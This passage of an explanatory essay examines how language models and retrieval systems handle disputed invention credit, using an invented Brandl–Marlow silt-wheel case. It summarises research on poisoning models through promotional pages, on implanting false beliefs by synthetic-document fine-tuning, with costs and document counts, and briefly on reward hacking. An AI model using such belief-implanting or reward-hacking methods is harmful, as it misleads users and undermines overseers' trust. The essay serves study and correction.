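Separate readers helped most when the main problem was false information. On RAMDocs, Llama answered only nine more questions correctly out of 500 (1.8 percentage points), which could be luck, though two other models gained 3 and 5.8 points. Almost two-thirds of Llama's responses were still wrong by this strict standard. All the methods did worse as the researchers added more false pages.

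A June 2026 follow-up, *X-MADAM-RAG*, is less encouraging. Its separate readers beat a single prompt on the original test, which used Chinese and English pages that disagreed. But the pages followed such a regular template that a program with a few fixed rules got a perfect score. When the researchers rewrote the pages in more natural language, the separate readers did worse than a single prompt.

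Separate readers don't solve the problem of copies either. In the silt wheel example, four readers would defend the company's biography, and none of them could tell that the other three had the same source. A better design might group the pages by origin first and assign one reader to each origin. This would also need less computation, because three rounds with five readers can take 18 calls to a model instead of one. There seems to be no published test of this design on questions of credit.

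### Weighting by credibility

Another approach is to give more weight to credible pages. In the calculation above, this means choosing a different r for each source. The main difficulty is deciding what to score.

Scoring the website is easy but unreliable, because the site's owner often didn't write the page. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of the ten websites that each AI search tool cited most. A newspaper's reputation is also a poor guide if the page is a reprinted press release from Marlow Pumps. A system that scored the newspaper at 95 per cent would multiply Marlow's odds by 19 based on her own company's claim.

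Small sources have the opposite problem. Suppose the only online copy of the 1928 journal is on a local engineering club's website. A system with no information about the club might set r at 50 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 1, so the page has no effect. Marlow's probability would stay at 94 per cent instead of falling to 46, even though the system had found the best evidence available.

It would be better to score a claim's source document by who wrote it, when, and what they could have known. This takes more work, and a model that judges credibility from its own weights may favour the version it already learned. Astute RAG shows the risk of choosing only one answer. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the score on the test with false pages from 21 to 34 per cent but cut the score on questions with several correct answers from 51.5 to 15 per cent.

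### Reporting a dispute that doesn't exist

A system could describe every disagreement it finds instead of choosing a side, but a promoter can exploit that. If independent histories all credit Brandl, one new page calling Marlow the true inventor would be enough to produce the answer "Historians disagree about who invented the silt wheel". The promoter would have succeeded, since people would now take her claim seriously. Separate readers might even make that answer more likely, because they protect a lone false page in the same way as a lone accurate one.

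A reasonable rule is to report a dispute only if each side has at least one source that is independent of the claimant and discusses the disputed point. The 1928 journal would count as such a source for Brandl. The company's biography wouldn't count for Marlow, however many websites had copied it, but the neighbour's diary might if it gave a date for her first working wheel.

The rule will sometimes leave out a person whose work no independent source covered at the time. In that case the answer can attribute the claim, for example by saying that Marlow's company describes her as the inventor. This tells the user who makes the claim without presenting it as a disagreement among historians.

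## Correcting the page, the training data or the model

Handling retrieved pages better can limit the damage from a wrong page but doesn't correct it. Suppose an auditor has established that Josef Brandl built the first silt wheel in 1928, and that Edith Marlow's Wikipedia biography wrongly credits her. The auditor can get the page corrected, and a model's developer can change the training data, the trained weights, or how the model answers questions about disputed credit. Correcting the page fixes one claim in one place, while a new answering policy affects answers about every dispute, including those nobody has audited.

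### The page

An auditor with no tie to either inventor can edit the biography and cite the 1928 engineering journal. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline covers clients and friends as well as employers, so an auditor hired by Brandl's family has a conflict of interest even if the correction is accurate. That auditor should post a request on the talk page, using a template that adds it to a queue for volunteers.

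According to Wikipedia's edit requests page, editors may delay, decline or ignore a request that is long or complicated, asks for several changes at once, or depends on a source behind a paywall. A good request therefore asks for one small change and leaves complaints about the rest of the biography for later. For example, it could ask editors to change "built the first silt wheel in 1931" to "built a silt wheel in 1931", citing the journal page that describes Brandl's wheel.

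Volunteers have no deadline for answering even a good request. In a 2019 opinion article in The Signpost, the writer complained that volunteers considered requests "at an unknown date according to unspecified criteria", and counted about a dozen Wikipedia pages where someone with a conflict of interest might start looking for advice. The writer partly blamed the requesters, saying that too many of them wrote at great length or had unrealistic goals. There seem to be no recent figures on how long replies take or how many requests succeed, although the requests and replies are public and somebody could count them.

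Correcting the page takes little work, and anyone can see the change and object to it. But somebody may change the sentence back, and the old claim may survive in the article on Marlow Pumps, in other language editions and in Wikidata. The auditor should search for those copies and check the page again after a few months.

### How long a correction takes to reach a model

Through retrieval, a correction could presumably reach chatbots within a day, as the hot-dog hoax did, though nobody seems to have timed one.

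Reaching the weights takes longer. Suppose a developer collects new data every R months and releases each model g months after its data ends. A correction made at a random time then waits an average of

R/2 + g

months. If R is 12 and g is 6 (invented values), the average wait is a year and the longest is 18 months.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) provide some real values for g. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and looked for the point where the answers suddenly got worse. This was late 2024 for Grok-4, about eight or nine months before its release, and December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4, five months before. Both models are old now, and current delays may differ.

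Claude Sonnet 4's average score also had a smaller drop in February 2023, from 1.25 to 0.93 out of 2. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have added only limited newer text after an initial round of training. Recent events may also have fewer pages because people keep writing about an event for years. Either way, a correction from the last year or two before the cutoff may have less effect than an older one. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4, for example, gave a date about a year too early.

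Correcting a page also leaves old versions of it around, a problem that news doesn't have. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's text each model predicted best. Models trained on The Pile best predicted text from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models best predicted text from 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

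Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to web crawls, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles. Software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. One collection, RefinedWeb, left out wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

A new training run may therefore not be enough. The RedPajama models lagged by about four years, but that is probably worse than usual, because other websites copy the most-edited articles more often than they copy others. An article on the silt wheel might have only a few old copies.

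### The training data

Developers can also deal with a suspect page before they train on it. The earlier toy example shows how the options compare. Two independent pages credit Brandl and one credits Marlow. A promoted Wikipedia article, which the model trains on three times, also credits Marlow. The last column adds two websites that copied the promoted article.

| What the developer does with the article | Marlow's share | Marlow's share with two copies elsewhere |
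|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 75% |
| Uses it once instead of three times | 50% | 67% |
| Removes it | 33% | 60% |
| Uses an older revision that credits Brandl | 17% | 38% |

Removing the article from the training data does little good if copies of it remain there, and it also removes whatever the article got right. Only 15 per cent of the earlier detector's flags were correct, so a developer who removed every article it flagged would lose five or six sound articles for every promotional one.

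The older revision does best here, but only because someone knew which revision to pick. An automatic rule might accept only sentences that have survived for a year. That would have kept out Wales's 2005 edits, which other editors soon reversed. But on a page that nobody watches, a promotional sentence survives as easily as a true one, and the rule would also delay genuine corrections by a year. Counting the unconnected editors who have worked on the article since the sentence appeared would probably be better, because at least some of them may have read it.

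Another approach is to keep all the text but label its source, in the hope that the model learns which sources are useful. The best-known evidence is Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on fictional biographies. An eighth of the training text was useful, and the rest was junk biographies of so many people that each person hardly ever appeared. They measured how much the models learned, relative to their size, about the people in the useful text.

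| Passes over the useful text | Loss from junk, no label | Loss from junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |

All the losses are relative to a model that saw the useful text 100 times and no junk. The label was a single special token at the start of each useful biography, and nothing in the training explained what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

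That comparison doesn't fit promotional editing, because the false sentence about Marlow is also on wikipedia.org and would get the same label as everything else there. If the label makes a model learn more from Wikipedia, the model will also learn more from Wikipedia's promotional edits. The junk in the experiment was also about other people and didn't contradict the useful text, so the result doesn't show that a label helps a model choose between two conflicting claims.

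Experiments on real web text gave similar results. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text, then leaving the addresses out in the final stage of training so that the model can work without them. This helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source.

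In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses did as well on average across nine tasks as one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training. That is a bit discouraging for a label such as "possibly promotional", which is more like a quality score than a web address.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short prompt. The result might also apply to short ordinary questions such as "Who invented the silt wheel?", but that is a guess.

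None of these studies used promotional text. A useful test would label individual passages instead of whole websites and then record which inventor the model names.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a few of a trained model's weights to alter one fact. Many methods treat some of the model's tables of weights as a memory, much like Schmidhuber's fast weights. A key k, which represents a subject such as "silt wheel", retrieves the value Wk. To make it retrieve a new value v* instead, the simplest change is

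W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For a different key k₂, the retrieved value changes by

(v* − Wk) (kᵀk₂) / (kᵀk),

which is zero if the two keys don't overlap. AlphaEdit, a leading method, restricts the change further so that it disturbs other stored facts as little as possible.

This protects unrelated facts, but it may also explain why edits often fail to carry over to related ones. "Josef Brandl" has a different key from "silt wheel", so the model may name him when asked who built the silt wheel but leave the device out when asked about his life. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) similarly reports that an edit to one fact carried over better to another when the two facts' gradients were more alike, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

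After changing the answer to "Who built the first silt wheel?" from Marlow to Brandl, an auditor should therefore check the facts around it:

| Check | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | Who built the first silt wheel? | Josef Brandl |
| The inventor's biography | What is Josef Brandl known for? | Building the first silt wheel |
| The rival's biography | What did Edith Marlow do? | She was the first to sell silt wheels |
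| The date | When did the first silt wheel appear? | 1928, not 1931 |
| The reverse question | What did Josef Brandl build in 1928? | The first silt wheel |
| Two steps | What nationality was the builder of the first silt wheel? | Brandl's, not Marlow's |
| An unrelated fact | What does Marlow Pumps make? | The same as before the edit |

The model may answer the question about Marlow wrongly by still calling her the builder, or by overcorrecting and denying sales that she did make.

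*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test that automates checks like these. *SUIT* (2025) gives results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit got only 21 per cent of the logical consequences right, and those edited with the paper's newer method got 26 per cent.

Two-step questions were also difficult. AlphaEdit scored 48 per cent when the question started from the edited subject, like the one about nationality. All three methods scored zero when the question started elsewhere, as in "Who built the first version of Marlow Pumps' best-known product?". That result is suspicious and could mean that the test had few such questions or a fault in the scoring. AlphaEdit worked well when questions used other names for the edited subject, but it scored only 60 per cent on facts that the edit should have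 left alone.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists another check, whether other valid answers survive the edit, which matters when credit is shared. Many edits replace one name with another. If Marlow and Brandl invented something independently, replacing Marlow with Brandl would turn one wrong answer into another. An answer such as "historians disagree" doesn't fit this name-for-name format.

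In the original 2023 tests, the best results came from simply stating the new fact in the model's input and leaving the weights alone.

### Training on synthetic documents

Developers can also approximate the effect of training a model on a web that had been accurate. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, they use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat a claim as true, then train the target model on them.

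Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts. They used 24 false claims, from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. For each claim, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested how deeply the claim had taken hold:

- Did the model use the claim in related tasks? A model trained to put the baking temperature for cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven.
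- Did the claim survive pressure? The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns.
- Did the model's internal activity resemble its activity for true statements?

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompts worked well on related tasks but failed under pressure. Synthetic documents usually succeeded on all three tests, except with the most absurd claims. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In a separate reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

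A claim about an obscure inventor should be fairly easy to implant in a model, because it is more like plausible news than a new law of gravity. The probability that the model assigned to a claim beforehand was a good predictor of whether it could be implanted. But all 24 claims in this comparison were false, and nobody seems to have used the method to correct a model's output about a real dispute over credit.

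The documents are also cheap to generate. All 40,000 cost between $16 and $80, depending on the model used and excluding the cost of training, and the effect usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000. Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another. Varying them helped the model apply the claim in related tasks.

Attributing the documents to well-known institutions made no difference. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models favour newspapers over novels, because that experiment gave each side the same number of texts. Here tens of thousands of documents all agreed, so credibility could make less difference.

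The side effects are harder to judge. Slocum and colleagues found that models tended to bring up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did putting a special tag before each synthetic document. Without these precautions, a model that learned about Brandl might mention him whenever someone asked about pumps.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a model with 8 billion parameters lost much of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River, after training on documents about a single false claim. Its scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed, so ordinary testing would have missed the damage.

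They trained one model to accept any claim they placed in a marked part of the prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, the model used new claims without mentioning the prompt in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions about them, up from 9 per cent before training. Compared with a model trained on one claim, it kept more of its ability to recognise invented things but gave up the claims more easily under pressure.

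This would let a developer correct many credit claims by keeping a list, without retraining the model for each one. But Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to present the claim as its own knowledge and counted any mention of the prompt as a failure. Someone asking about a disputed invention needs the model to state where the claim came from.

Synthetic documents may also work better for single facts than for general behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving more widely after it learned to cheat on tasks, but it didn't. It is probably easier to teach a model that Brandl built the first silt wheel than to teach it to credit inventors fairly.

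### The answering policy

Developers influence general behaviour through fine-tuning and written guidelines. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to cite sources where appropriate and to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The assistant should also "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is close to Wikipedia's idea of due weight.

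In disputes over credit, the widely accepted account often differs from the one the evidence supports. If most books credit Marlow but the documents from the time favour Brandl, the guideline doesn't settle which account an answer should emphasise. It would be more useful to tell the user that Brandl built the first silt wheel and that many books credit Marlow.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default behaviour. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn it off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. It isn't clear whether this permission would cover a Marlow Pumps chatbot that left out Brandl. OpenAI also lets developers and users adjust the point of view, but its guidelines for ChatGPT itself prohibit third-party changes that could introduce biases or omissions and make it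 harder for users to form informed opinions.

Models don't always follow such guidelines. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Each point had fewer than three prompts on average, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about disputed inventions. The prompts were also everyday requests without tricks, and the automatic grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest.

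A developer could apply the same method to credit by training a model on questions and sample answers about some disputes, then testing it on others. The training set should include many inventions that nobody disputes, so that the model doesn't learn to treat all credit as contested. This approach is attractive mainly because it could improve answers about disputes that no auditor has looked at. But it can't supply missing facts, so a model that has never learned about Brandl will still need search to name him.

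### Who decides who deserves the credit?

Every correction requires someone to decide who deserves the credit, and the tools for making corrections can also spread a wrong decision. Slocum and colleagues' results show this, since their method was very effective at implanting falsehoods. An auditor may be working for one of the claimants, and a developer may have an interest too. Google, for instance, develops Gemini, and its researchers wrote the transformer paper, which is part of the argument over credit for attention.

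A biased edit to Wikipedia appears in the revision history, and anyone can criticise a published guideline. But if a developer changes the weights or filters the training data, users see only different answers and can't tell why. That makes misuse harder for outsiders to detect, which is a good reason to reserve changes to the weights for claims that the evidence settles, and to handle open disputes on the page or through the answering policy.

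Published criteria can still be biased, but they make the decision easier to challenge because critics can dispute the rule as well as a single verdict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for how models behave, and Anthropic wrote that publishing its constitution lets people see which behaviour it intends. Anthropic also uses Claude and the constitution to create synthetic training data, so the published text helps shape the model directly. Criteria for credit should be more specific than either document and set out which acts count as inventing or founding, what kind of evidence carries the most weight, and when a claimant's own account is enough.

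The auditor can also send both sides the draft verdict and the evidence, give them the same deadline, and publish their replies. This could favor Marlow Pumps, which has lawyers and a publicity department, while Brandl may have no living relatives to respond. The auditor should therefore change the verdict only in response to new evidence, not the volume of complaints, and could ask an independent historian to speak for Brandl.

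Reporting a dispute instead of deciding who is right leaves the auditor with less to judge. It suits disputes over words such as "founder", where people agree on most of the facts. But the auditor still has to decide whether a dispute is real.

Finally, the developer should run the whole audit again on disputes that the correction wasn't meant to touch. The number of disputes matters. If a correction disturbs a share h of unrelated disputes, the chance of catching at least one of them in a random sample of n is

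1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is 5 per cent, auditing 20 disputes gives only a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one change, and a 95 per cent chance requires 59 disputes. Even these figures assume that the auditors catch every change they examine.

Fine-tuning on any text can change some of a model's answers, so the developer should also train a second copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text and compare the two. The test should cover similar subjects, such as other water filters and other inventors called Brandl, as well as made-up devices that the model should not recognise. If the corrected model credits Brandl with the silt wheel but now also credits him with the centrifugal pump, the developer should withdraw the correction and start again.
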